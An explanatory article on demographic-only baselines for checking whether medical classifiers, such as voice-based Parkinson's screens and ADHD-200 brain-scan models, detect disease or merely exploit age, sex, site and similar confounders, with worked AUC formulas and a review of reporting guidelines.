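# Demographic-only baselines: testing whether a classifier has learned its task or is reading age, sex and race

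## What is a demographic-only baseline, and what is it meant to catch?

A demographic-only baseline is a simple model that makes predictions using only demographic details, such as a person's age or sex. Researchers compare it with a more elaborate model meant to detect something other than demographics, usually an illness, from a voice recording, a scan or some other measurement. If the simple model predicts about as well, the elaborate model's score is not evidence that it has learned to detect the illness.

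The check takes very little effort, but researchers often leave it out. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 published studies on detecting Parkinson's disease from the voice and found that none reported such a baseline. The project grew out of a summer school, where participants new to voice research spotted the age problem in a public collection of recordings within hours.

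### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to screen for a lung disease by voice. It records patients at a hospital clinic, nearly all over sixty-five, as they hold a long "ah". It also recruits healthy volunteers, mostly students and junior staff, for comparison.

The team knows whether the person in each recording is ill or healthy. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls this answer the label, and the inputs a model uses to predict it the features. Here the features are measurements of the sound, such as pitch, loudness and roughness. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. The team uses most of the recordings as training data. A computer adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs for these recordings match the labels as closely as possible. The remaining recordings, from people who played no part in training, are the test data. A classifier that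 had only memorised its training recordings would do badly on the test data.

Suppose the test data come from four patients, aged 78, 74, 69 and 47, and six healthy volunteers, aged 24, 28, 31, 35, 42 and 55.

Accuracy is the share of people the classifier gets right. A model that ignores the recordings and always answers "healthy" is 60% accurate, because 60% of the people are healthy. That 60% is the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and any accuracy figure should be compared with it. The rate is especially high when a condition is rare. Google gives the example of a model that is 99.93% accurate but has no predictive power, because it never predicts an event that occurs 25 times in 36,524.

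Most medical studies therefore also report the AUC ("area under the curve"). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain it as the share of all possible pairs of one ill and one healthy person in which the model gives the ill person the higher score. A model that cannot tell the groups apart gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

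Four patients and six volunteers make 24 patient-volunteer pairs. Suppose the voice classifier orders 22 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.92. That would look excellent in a paper's summary.

We can also rank the ten people by age, without using the recordings. Only the order of the scores matters for an AUC (as Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave it unchanged), so age in years can serve as the score. The patient is older than the volunteer in 23 of the 24 pairs, the exception being the patient of 47 and the volunteer of 55. Age alone therefore has an AUC of 0.96.

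### Why the test data do not expose the problem

This matters because a voice carries plenty of information about age. Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, note that the vocal folds waste with age, breath support weakens, and pitch and its steadiness change. Software can use such changes to estimate a speaker's age fairly well. *Tessellated Linear Model for Age Prediction from Voice* (2025) describes earlier work that reduced the average error from 5.0 years to 4.7. The age gap between the invented patients and students is several times that error.

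Age in the example is a confounder, meaning a variable related to both the input and the label, which can link the two without the mechanism of interest (here, damaged lungs) being involved. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, give a useful, stricter definition. A variable confounds a predictive model when it affects the input data and its link with the label in the sample differs from its link in the population where the model will be used. Age meets this definition because the team compared pensioners with students, while a real clinic would use the test on people with a cough, sick and healthy, most of them of similar age. A higher rate of illness among old people would not be enough by itself.

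A classifier that exploits the age gap is using a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder or different conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small neural network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about what they looked like.

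The first batch of new pictures could not have revealed this, because the pattern that misled the network was present there too. The same is true of the ten people above. The team drew its test data from the same clinic and the same pool of students as its training data, so a rule based on age works on both. Testing on held-out data can reveal that a classifier has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a pattern that runs through the whole collection.

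A classifier that never receives anyone's age can still use other features that stand in for it. A feature that carries information about a characteristic without naming it is called a proxy. Google's fairness glossary gives the example of a postal code, which can indicate income, race or ethnicity. In the voice study, a slight tremor or a drop in pitch might indicate age. Kafentzis and Arvaniti note that if the sound features correlate with age, deleting the age column does not delete the information, and a flexible enough model may reconstruct a rule based on age from the remaining features. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reports that fairness researchers have little faith in hiding an attribute, for much the same reason.

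### The three models

The remedy is to measure how far age and sex get on their own, and that takes three models.

The task model, which is the classifier under test, receives the signal of interest (here, the voice) and no demographic variables. The demographic-only baseline receives only demographic variables, such as age or sex, and predicts the same label for the same people. The combined model receives the demographic variables and either the signal or the task model's score.

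Comparing the baseline with the task model tests whether age and sex alone could account for the task model's score. Comparing the combined model with the baseline tests whether the recording adds anything to what age and sex already predict, which may matter more to a doctor. The baseline is usually much smaller than the task model. Shukla and colleagues, for example, compared a standard statistical formula with two inputs, age and sex, to an audio network with about 86 million parameters.

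Keeping the names apart matters because published "voice" models are sometimes combined models. Kafentzis and Arvaniti discuss an earlier Swedish study that reached an AUC of 0.82 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Its inputs included age and gender, which its own analysis ranked among the most influential, so the 0.82 cannot be credited to voice alone. *Enhancing Early Detection of Alzheimer’s Disease*, which uses voice and video, handles this better. Its main model is also combined, but the researchers retested it without age and sex, and then tested age and sex alone, using the same procedure each time. Age and sex alone had an AUC of 0.794.

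The same design works with data other than voice recordings. *Prediction of Verbal Abilities From Brain Connectivity Data Across the Lifespan* compares predictions from brain scans with predictions from age, sex and education, and with predictions from all of these combined. Baselines can also test rival explanations that aren't demographic. *Conversational speech for respiratory triage in primary care* uses six "confounder baselines", which cover the patient's age and sex as well as the city and the month of the visit. Influenza peaks in winter, so the month alone might predict it fairly well.

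### Two worries, and how they come apart

People run the check for two reasons, and it helps to keep them separate from the start.

One worry is that the model has learned the wrong thing and its score will not hold elsewhere. If the invented classifier learned only age, then at a clinic where every visitor is over sixty-five, it will call nearly everyone ill and will no longer score 0.92.

The other worry is that the model treats groups of people unfairly. In the example, the age rule's mistakes fall on the patient of 47, whom it misses, and the healthy volunteer of 55, whom it flags. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) expect shortcuts like this to concentrate errors among patients who are unusual for their condition, such as men with breast cancer.

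Law or ethics restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as age, sex and race, which are called protected attributes. A US federal rule (section 92.210 in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations) forbids the health programs it covers from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure those characteristics. A search for such inputs might miss a voice classifier with no age column, but the general prohibition would still apply to how a clinic uses it.

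Both problems often occur together. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect narrowed leg arteries from images of the calf, and varied how many of the diseased people in the training data were men. When all the diseased people were men, the AUC dropped by 0.21 on test data with the disease spread evenly between the sexes. The gap between women and men in missed diagnoses also tended to widen as the training data became more lopsided. The study had only 147 people, so the figures are rough, but the two failures clearly had the same cause.

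A model that performs unequally across groups need not be using a demographic shortcut. Brown and colleagues examined a skin-condition model that was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. The acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, so the model could have been using age as a shortcut. To test this, they trained many versions of the model that encoded more or less information about age. Fairness did not change systematically with the amount of age information, and they concluded that the cause was probably something other than a shortcut.

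A model can also learn the wrong thing from something other than age and sex, and a baseline built from those two would not reveal it. In the recordings that Shukla and colleagues studied, every Canadian participant in the Parkinson's and dementia comparisons was a patient. A classifier could therefore improve its score by detecting some quirk of the Canadian recordings.

Using a demographic variable is sometimes justified. Brown and colleagues note that melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin and breast cancer is more common in women. A model that ignored such facts might serve patients worse. The justification depends on whether the link holds among the patients doctors will use the model on, and a high score on the original test data does not establish this. When the same researchers deliberately widened the age gap between X-ray patients with and without fluid around the lungs,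 the average AUC rose slightly, from 0.882 to 0.901, while fairness between age groups got much worse.

### Four possible results

How well demographics predict a label depends heavily on the label. In *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting disease with an electronic nose that samples the breath, age alone identified the healthy participants with an AUC of 0.967, because they were mostly young. For some of the diseases, it did no better than chance. Comparing the baseline's score with the task model's has four possible outcomes, and each raises different questions.

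1. The baseline scores near chance. In *Breath-Dx* this happened with liver disease, where models with demographic inputs alone reached 0.5 at most and models using the breath sensors passed 0.65. Does such a result clear the task model of having taken a shortcut, or only of having taken this one?
2. The baseline scores above chance but below the task model. How much of the task model's score could age and sex have supplied, and is the remaining gap larger than luck would produce with so few people?
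3. The two score the same. Kafentzis and Arvaniti met this when they tested on their whole group of speakers: the demographic, voice and combined models were statistically indistinguishable. Has the task model then learned nothing but age, or could it have learned something real that happens to earn the same score?
4. The baseline scores above the task model. For lung cancer in *Breath-Dx*, age alone had an AUC of 0.678 and the overall sensor model 0.530. Is the signal worthless in such a case, or might it still hold information that age does not?

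## How is the baseline built and compared with the task model?

A badly built baseline can distort any of these four results. If researchers test the baseline and the task model on different people, or use a baseline formula too simple to capture how the outcome varies with age, sex and race, the baseline will usually score too low and the task model will look better than it is.

### Choosing the variables

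The baseline usually uses age and sex, because most studies record them and both affect voices, scans and movements. Researchers can add education, income, hospital site or IQ, but each addition changes what the baseline tests.

Education and income matter when the label depends on a memory test, where people with more schooling tend to do better, or on a diagnosis that richer people can get sooner. A baseline that includes them tests whether the recording or scan predicts the label better than the answers on an intake form.

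Hospital site reflects how the team recruited people, so a baseline that includes it tests for lopsided recruitment. Site can be a very strong predictor. In Shukla and colleagues' dementia comparison, 70 of the 73 patients were Canadian and all 148 healthy participants came from the United States. A model that used only country and scored Canadians higher would rank 70 patients above every healthy participant and tie the other three with all of them. Counting each tie as half, its AUC would be 0.98. Age alone reached 0.905 and the voice model 0.895.

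IQ is different again, because an illness may lower the test score. A baseline with IQ may beat a brain scan because the IQ test picks up the illness itself rather than a confounder. Such a baseline is still useful for checking whether the scan adds anything to a cheap test. One entry in the ADHD-200 competition, a contest to diagnose attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder from brain scans, used IQ and site alongside age and sex. A variable that doctors used to make the diagnosis is even worse. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), which accompanies a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, notes that authors may need to confirm that no input helped to define the outcome.

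The safest approach is to start with age and sex alone, then add the other variables in stages and report the score at each stage. If the only baseline includes every variable, a reader cannot tell which ones account for its score.

### Using the same people and the same splits

The baseline and the task model must be tested on the same people. One of the 253 participants in the Parkinson's comparison lacked demographic details, so Shukla and colleagues compared the models on the other 252. Leaving out one person hardly matters, but if a third of the patients had no recorded age, and these were the sickest, testing the baseline on the rest and the voice model on everyone would give the two models different tasks.

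Small studies rarely have enough people for a separate test group, so they often use cross-validation. The researchers divide the people into, say, five groups, called folds. They train a model on four folds, use it to predict the labels in the fifth, and repeat this until they have predictions for every fold. Each person then has an out-of-fold prediction, meaning one from a model that was not trained on that person. The baseline should use the same folds as the task model, so that both are trained on the same people each time.

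All of a person's recordings must be in the same fold. The Parkinson's comparison used 2,131 recordings, about eight per person. If some of a man's recordings were in the training data and the rest in the test data, the voice model could do well just by recognising him. Similarly, a flexible baseline model given exact ages could learn that the woman aged 67.4 is a patient. The expanded checklist therefore includes confirming that each person's records were kept in one fold.

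The baseline and the task model also have to be scored the same way. Shukla and colleagues averaged the voice model's outputs over each person's recordings, so that each person counted once, as in the baseline. The method of combining folds has to match too. When they pooled all the out-of-fold predictions and calculated one AUC, the voice model got 0.843. The average of its five fold AUCs was 0.866. Age alone had a pooled AUC of 0.875, which was 0.032 above the voice model's pooled AUC. Comparing it with the voice model's fold average instead would have shrunk the gap to 0.009.

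### Making the baseline strong enough

The standard baseline is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. If age is the only input, the predicted risk can only rise steadily or fall steadily with age, which is probably good enough for Parkinson's disease.

A baseline that ranks people from youngest to oldest fails when the chance of being a patient doesn't steadily rise or fall with age. Suppose patients and healthy volunteers both have an average age of 60, but the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 5 years for patients and 15 for volunteers. Ranking by age gives an AUC of 0.5. But someone close to 60 is much more likely to be a patient than someone of 35 or 85, and if both sets of ages follow a bell curve, a model that scores people by how close they are to 60 has an AUC of 0.80. A voice model could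 learn to do this from how old speakers sound, and because the baseline's AUC is only 0.5, the model's 0.80 would look like evidence that it detects the disease.

Age and sex can also work in combination. Suppose an illness strikes mainly young men and old women. Age and sex may each predict nothing alone, and a formula that just adds their effects may do no better. The baseline then needs an age-by-sex interaction, a term that lets the effect of age differ between men and women. Researchers can add this term and a curve for age to a logistic regression, or use a method such as decision trees that can find both patterns without added terms.

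Another option is to train the same kind of model on the demographic variables as on the signal. Wang, Tsitsi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Microsaccade Dynamics During Visual Fixation as Markers for Parkinson's Disease*, where they tried to detect the disease from the tiny involuntary eye movements people make while staring at a dot. Their best classifier, a type that can draw curved boundaries between groups, was 77.4% accurate. The same type trained on age and sex alone was 63.1% accurate.

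That comparison still favoured the eye movements somewhat. The researchers tried ten types of model on the eye data and picked the best by its results on the same 84 people, but they tried only one baseline. Six of the ten eye-movement models were no more than about 63% accurate, which is no better than the baseline using age and sex. A stricter comparison would also try several kinds of baseline, and would select both the eye-movement model and the baseline using only the training data. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own study. They decided when to stop training the voice model by checking its score on the held-out fold, which inflated its score but not the baseline's.

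When the training data include few people, a flexible baseline can fit chance patterns and score lower on the held-out fold than a simple one. In the Parkinson's comparison, adding sex to age lowered the AUC from 0.875 to 0.869. It is reasonable to report both a simple and a flexible baseline, and to compare the task model with whichever scores higher.

### Testing the difference

Both scores depend partly on who happened to take part, so the next step is to test whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. Checking whether the two confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably consistent with the data) overlap is a common shortcut that can give the wrong answer.

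Shukla and colleagues, for example, compared a voice model with age alone in a subset of 28 Parkinson's patients and 28 healthy people matched on age and sex. The voice model's AUC was 0.760, with a 95% interval from 0.628 to 0.877. Age alone had an AUC of 0.504. They give no interval for that figure, but the standard formula for an uninformative score puts it at roughly 0.35 to 0.66. The two intervals overlap, but this doesn't show that the models are equally good. The estimated difference was 0.256, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.475, which excludes zero. If the models were equally good, the voice model would have had to score above its true AUC by chance while the baseline scored below its own, which is less likely than either alone.

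A proper test works on the difference directly, and takes account of the fact that both models faced the same people. A group of unusually clear-cut patients may raise both scores at once, and that shared luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. There are two common methods:

- The bootstrap imitates running the study again. A computer draws people at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until it has a new sample of the same size. It calculates both AUCs for that sample and subtracts one from the other. After a couple of thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.
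- The DeLong test reaches a similar answer by formula. For each patient, it takes the share of healthy people whom the patient outranks under each model, and for each healthy person, the share of patients who rank higher. The AUC is the average of these shares. How much they vary from person to person, and how far they rise and fall together under the two models, determines the uncertainty of the difference.

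Neither method can prove that two models are equal. Among all the Parkinson's participants, the interval for the voice model's advantage over age ran from −0.088 to 0.032, so the voice model could be clearly worse than age or slightly better.

For accuracy, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the people whom one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Wang and colleagues used it to compare their ten eye-movement models with one another, but they don't report a comparison with the demographic baseline. Their percentages imply that the eye-movement model got 65 of the 84 people right and the baseline got 53. If the eye-movement model was right about everyone the baseline got right, plus 12 more, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tries. If the two models were never wrong about the same person, the split would be 31 to 19, and one at least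 that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Researchers can't tell from the published totals which case is closer to the truth, so they need to run the test on the individual predictions.

### Why 50% is the wrong yardstick for accuracy

Wang and colleagues describe all ten models as better than a random baseline because each was more than 50% accurate. But 46 of the 84 people had Parkinson's disease, so a model that always predicted Parkinson's would be 54.8% accurate. This majority-class rate is the fairer comparison, because a classifier that learns nothing useful from its inputs will tend to minimise its errors by predicting the more common label.

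The scores to compare in the eye-movement study are 54.8% from always guessing the more common label, 63.1% from using age and sex, and 77.4% from using eye movements.

Researchers can also report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of ill people the model correctly labels ill) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly labels healthy). A model that gives everyone the same label scores 100% on one and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. This measure suits studies that train the baseline to treat both labels as equally important, as Shukla and colleagues did. Weighting the labels equally moves the cutoff between "ill" and "healthy", which can push ordinary accuracy below the majority-class rate even when the baseline is informative.

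### Estimating the baseline from a table of participants

Most studies don't report a demographic-only baseline, but many include a table describing the patients and the comparison group. A reader can use that table to estimate how well age or sex alone would have distinguished the two groups.

Take sex first, or any other attribute that people either have or lack. Let p₁ be the share of patients who have it and p₀ the share of healthy people who do. Pick one patient and one healthy person at random, and give the higher score to whoever has the attribute. The patient wins if only the patient has it, which happens with probability p₁(1 − p₀). The patient loses with probability p₀(1 − p₁). All other pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half a win. The AUC is therefore one half, plus half the difference between the chances of winning and losing. When we subtract one chance from the other,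 the p₁p₀ terms cancel and leave

AUC = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)/2

If 70% of patients and 50% of healthy people are men, a baseline that uses only sex has an AUC of 0.60. If the attribute is more common among healthy people, the same calculation applies with the two shares swapped.

For age, let m₁ and s₁ be the mean and standard deviation among patients, and m₀ and s₀ the same figures for healthy people. Suppose both sets of ages roughly follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). The age gap between a random patient and a random healthy person then follows a bell curve too. Its mean is m₁ − m₀. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is s₁² + s₀², because the variances of independent quantities add even when we subtract one quantity from the other. The AUC is the probability that this gap is above zero:

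AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀)/√(s₁² + s₀²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x, which any spreadsheet can calculate. If patients are aged 65 ± 8 and healthy people 60 ± 8, dividing the gap of 5 by 11.3 gives 0.44, and the AUC is about 0.67. Even a five-year age difference therefore puts the AUC well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

A baseline that uses both age and sex does better than one that uses either alone. If a study had both this age gap and the 70% and 50% shares of men, with age and sex unrelated within each group, the best rule would have an AUC of about 0.70.

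Shukla and colleagues published both the participant details and the baselines, which makes it possible to check the formulas.

| Variable and group | Patients | Healthy people | Formula | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, Parkinson's, all ages | 56.6% men | 47.6% men | 0.545 | 0.543 |
| Age, Parkinson's, 60 to 80 | 71.4 ± 5.8 | 70.0 ± 6.5 | 0.564 | 0.568 |
| Age, Parkinson's, 55 to 85 | 73.0 ± 7.1 | 68.9 ± 7.2 | 0.657 | 0.655 |
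| Age, Parkinson's, all ages | 72.3 ± 8.7 | 44.8 ± 19.3 | 0.903 | 0.875 |
| Age, dementia, all ages | 74.9 ± 7.6 | 44.7 ± 19.3 | 0.927 | 0.905 |

The estimates are very close in the narrower age ranges. They are slightly too high for the full groups, probably because the healthy controls' ages did not follow the bell curve used in the formula. In the Parkinson's comparison, a bell curve with the controls' mean and spread would put about 27 of the 147 between ages 60 and 80, but 45 were in that range. With more controls as old as the patients, age separated the groups less well than estimated.

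The formula can also give too low a value. If patients were aged 60 ± 5 and volunteers 60 ± 15, it would give 0.5, but a flexible baseline would get 0.80. A large difference between the two standard deviations is a warning sign even when the means match.

Before using the formula, a reader should check what "±" means in the table, because some papers use it for the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. With 100 people, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, and using it in the formula would make age look like an almost perfect predictor. If a paper gives the median and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the ages), dividing the range by 1.35 gives a rough standard deviation.

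Shukla and colleagues describe a web-based speech study by Rahman and colleagues, which detected Parkinson's disease with an AUC of 0.753 but did not test age alone. The patients' mean age was 65.9, and the comparison group's was 58.0. If the standard deviation in both groups was 8 years, the formula gives an AUC of 0.76 for age alone. If it was 12 years, the formula gives 0.68. These estimates are rough because Rahman and colleagues excluded people under 50, so the ages may not follow a bell curve. They are still close enough to 0.753 that readers should want to see the real age-only baseline before attributing the result to speech.

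We can use the same arithmetic to infer what a published baseline has learned. In the eye-movement study, the two groups had nearly the same median age, 64 and 63, but 65% of the patients were men, compared with 39% of the healthy people. The formula gives an AUC of 0.63 for sex. A rule that labels every man as having Parkinson's and every woman as healthy would correctly identify 30 of the 46 patients and 23 of the 38 healthy people. These proportions exactly match the sensitivity and specificity that Wang and colleagues report for their baseline, so it had probably learned that rule and nothing about age.

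Such an audit cannot replace the real baseline, because it includes no paired test and misses nonlinear effects. It also requires a published demographic table. Only 7 of the 13 voice studies that Shukla and colleagues reviewed gave the age distribution of both groups.

### What the reporting guidelines require

The main guideline for studies of this kind, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), has a 27-item checklist that does not include a demographic-only baseline.

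Several checklist items would make a demographic-only baseline easier to build or judge. Authors should describe the participants, including their demographics (item 20b), which provides some of the information needed for the formulas. However, the item doesn't explicitly require separate descriptions of patients and healthy people. Authors should also explain how they handled each input, including any curves or transformations (12b), and how they made any comparisons between models (12e). They should give results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as age groups (23a). But a team could do all of this without finding out whether age alone does as well as its model. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist covers how to report a study and does not prescribe how to carry one out.

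*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool for judging whether a study's results are biased, lists 34 questions, and again none covers a demographic baseline. An assessor could still fault a study that compared elderly patients with students, because one question is whether the choice of participants produced a representative dataset. Others cover leaks between training and test data.

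Later additions to TRIPOD+AI cover other topics. The EQUATOR Network's *TRIPOD + AI statement* page lists a 2025 extension for studies that use large language models. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) gives a method for scoring how completely a study reports its methods, and *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline* (2026) describes a planned extension on sharing code.

*Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* comes a little closer by recommending head-to-head comparisons of existing models, to avoid accumulating new ones that add nothing. A formula based on age and sex is about the simplest comparison for a new model, but researchers who look only for published models would probably overlook it. Shukla and colleagues want to make this baseline a minimum reporting requirement for voice studies.

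## What follows when demographics alone beat the task model?

The best-known case is the ADHD-200 Global Competition of 2011, in which teams tried to diagnose attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from brain scans. The highest-scoring entry used no scans, only facts such as each child's sex, IQ and research site. In 2026, an entry that used only age won a challenge based on sleep recordings.

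### The competition

Eight research sites pooled data on 973 children and young people. Each person had an anatomical brain scan and at least one resting functional MRI scan, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The organisers also supplied age, sex, handedness, site and, for most people, IQ scores. They released the diagnoses of 776 people for training and withheld those of the other 197.

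Twenty-one teams sorted the 197 people into three classes: typically developing, ADHD of the inattentive type, and ADHD of the combined type, which adds hyperactivity and impulsiveness. Teams earned one point for each correct answer and half a point for correctly identifying ADHD but choosing the wrong type. The organisers left two people out of the scoring, so the maximum score was 195.

*ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) describes the University of Alberta's entry. The team tried many ways of diagnosing ADHD from the scans and, as a control, trained a logistic classifier on the personal data alone. None of the scan models beat the control. The project manager called this "very frustrating" in a comment on Yarkoni's (2011) blog post, *brain-based prediction of ADHD*. The team submitted the control, which was 62.52% accurate and earned 124 points, the best result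 on both measures.

The organisers nevertheless named Johns Hopkins University the winner, with 60.51% and 119 points. The original call for entries, which Craddock forwarded in *ADHD-200 Announces 2011 Global Competition* (2011), offered the prize for the "Highest Performance Imaging-Based" algorithm. According to the organisers' results page, which Yarkoni quotes, Alberta's approach was not consistent with the intent of the competition. The Child Mind Institute's press release, *Johns Hopkins Team Wins 'ADHD-200 Global Competition' to Develop Imaging-Based Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2011), credits Hopkins with the most points "of the eligible competitors" and later acknowledges Alberta's higher score.

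The winners, Caffo, Eloyan and colleagues, wrote in *SMART thoughts on the ADHD 200 Data Analysis Competition* (2011) that the process seemed unfair to Alberta. They supported the aim of getting many people to examine the scans, but thought the rule was too vague about how much entries had to use the scans.

### How big was Alberta's lead?

The percentages imply that Alberta diagnosed about 122 people correctly and Hopkins 118. A gap of four can't be significant under McNemar's test, whichever people each team got wrong. Even if Alberta correctly diagnosed everyone Hopkins did plus four more, all four disagreements would favor the same team by chance one time in eight. The competition therefore doesn't show that personal data are better than scans.

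Even a tie with Alberta's baseline counted against the scans, because the Hopkins entry used the personal data too. Eloyan, Muschelli and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automated diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactive disorder using magnetic resonance imaging* that all their models included age, sex, handedness, IQ and site. The combined model that Hopkins entered did no better than Alberta's baseline.

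Most of the other entries did much worse. The organisers put chance at 33% or 38.75%, depending on the method of guessing, and reported that all teams but one had beaten it. But 55% of the test group were typically developing, so a team could have earned about 108 points by giving everyone that label. Colby, Rudie and colleagues (2012), in *Insights into multimodal imaging classification of ADHD*, estimate that around half of the scan-based entries would have scored higher by doing this. Their own entry came fourth with 110.5 points.

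Early in the contest, Colby and colleagues trained a classifier on age, sex, site and IQ, and estimated that it would be 62.7% accurate and earn about 127 points. They still chose to use the scans, partly because they suspected that the personal data reflected how each site had recruited people, and expected scans to work better on new cases. That expectation was reasonable, but the scans did not work better on this test.

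### Alberta's own comparison

The Alberta team's paper compares personal data with scans more directly. It uses ten-fold cross-validation on 668 of the training participants, leaving out 108 whose functional scans were of questionable quality. These are the best accuracies:

| Task | Always "healthy" | Best scan model | Best personal-data model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD or healthy | 64.2% | 70.7% | 75.0% |
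| Three classes | 64.2% | 66.0% | 69.0% |

The personal-data model's lead over the scan model was statistically significant for distinguishing people with ADHD from healthy people (p = 0.04, one-tailed) but not for the three-class task (p = 0.08). Those p-values are probably too small, because the test treats the ten folds as independent even though their training sets overlap heavily. On the other hand, the team tried dozens of scan models and only ten personal-data models for each task, so picking the best of each should have favoured the scans.

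After the contest, the organisers released the diagnoses of 171 of the 197 held-out people. The personal-data model that had reached 75.0% accuracy in cross-validation reached 65.5% on this group. Another model, which had reached 74.5% in cross-validation, reached 69.0%. The majority-class rate was 55.0%. The paper doesn't report how any scan model scored on these 171 people, so the held-out results show that the personal data were informative but not that they beat the scans.

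Many of the scan models diagnosed their own training participants perfectly but did no better than the majority-class rate on new ones. Brown, Sidhu and colleagues take the perfect scores as a sign that the scans contain useful diagnostic information. This is weak evidence because, in their main example, they chose the brain regions for their differences between patients and controls in the training data, so a good fit to those same people was to be expected.

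### Where the personal data got their power

The published participant tables are detailed enough to estimate how well each variable would classify participants on its own, using the formulas given earlier. The figures for sex and IQ come from Alberta's training group. The ages come from *Evaluation of Pattern Recognition and Feature Extraction Methods in ADHD Prediction* (Sato, Hoexter and colleagues, 2012), which studied 929 people from the same dataset. The site counts come from Colby and colleagues.

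| Variable | ADHD | Typically developing | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 11.6 ± 3.0 years | 12.3 ± 3.5 years | 0.56 |
| Sex | 79% boys | 52% boys | 0.63 |
| Full-scale IQ | 106 ± 14 | 114 ± 13 | 0.66 |
| Site | 0% to 55% of each site's participants | 45% to 100% | 0.73 |

Site was the strongest clue to diagnosis in the training data. New York University contributed 123 people with ADHD and 99 without, and the Kennedy Krieger Institute 22 with and 61 without. Pittsburgh and Washington University in St. Louis together contributed 150 typically developing people and nobody with ADHD.

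Sex and site were especially useful together. Colby and colleagues report both for 764 people. Labelling everyone typically developing would be right for 491 of them, or 64.3%. Labelling boys from New York, Oregon and the Dutch NeuroIMAGE project as having ADHD instead corrects 133 errors and introduces 76, raising accuracy to 71.7%. I chose this rule by looking at the same people, so the figure is slightly inflated, but the rule uses only two facts about each child and roughly matches the accuracy of Alberta's best scan model.

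Site predicted diagnosis less well in the held-out data. Washington University contributed nobody, and four of Pittsburgh's nine people had ADHD. Ranking the sites in the same order as before gives an AUC of about 0.60 for the 171 people with released diagnoses. Sex predicted diagnosis better, with an AUC of about 0.65. Lopsided recruitment at a few sites therefore does not fully explain Alberta's success.

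### What the result implies about the scans

Yarkoni's follow-up post, *more on the ADHD-200 competition results* (2011), highlights a comment by Russ Poldrack. Poldrack argued that if age, sex, handedness and IQ predict the diagnosis this well, a successful scan model might be detecting correlates of those variables instead of the disorder.

Alberta's best scan model for distinguishing people with ADHD from healthy people averaged each point's signal over the whole scan. This discards the changes over time that functional MRI is meant to capture and leaves a coarse map of average brightness. The paper notes that brightness differed between sites. The team rescaled each scan, but the pattern across the brain could still have revealed which scanner produced it. Nobody tested whether the model relied on this. Site and sex can give about 71% accuracy, so a score of 70.7% is not evidence that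 the model found a sign of ADHD in the brain.

The Alberta entry that beat the scans used more than demographics. Its inputs also included three IQ scores and site, which the organisers' description of the entry omits. In the training data, a baseline using only sex would have been no more accurate than always predicting the majority class, because typically developing children outnumbered those with ADHD even among boys. Age differed too little between the groups to add much. A purely demographic baseline would therefore probably have been less accurate than the best scan model, and the team might have concluded that the scans were working.

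IQ also complicates the comparison because part of the IQ gap may reflect ADHD itself. Colby and colleagues cite research suggesting that low IQ and ADHD share genetic causes, and a commenter on Yarkoni's first post suggests that people with ADHD respond less consistently on timed tests. The case against the scan model's 70.7% still holds, though, because the rule based on sex and site doesn't use IQ.

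The scans may still contain information about ADHD. Caffo and colleagues point out that most of the imaging data is noise for this purpose, and that a model given a few useful measurements among billions of useless ones can do worse than a model given no imaging data. In Alberta's analysis, each processed functional scan contained about 70 million numbers, and there were only 668 people to learn from.

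They also argue that something can matter biologically without improving predictions. Suppose 50 children with ADHD take a drug and 50 take a placebo, and a year later eight of the first group and one of the second are free of symptoms. The drug probably works. But most children in both groups still have ADHD, so that remains the best guess for every child, and knowing who took the drug doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

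The Hopkins team found a possible example in the part of the brain that controls movement. Activity in two neighbouring areas was less correlated in people with combined-type ADHD (0.08 on average) than in controls (0.17). Because people varied so much, this difference would give an AUC of only about 0.62, slightly lower than sex gives. It was also the clearest of ten comparisons, and it narrowly missed significance in one of the team's three statistical models. The difference is worth studying further but is not much use for diagnosis.

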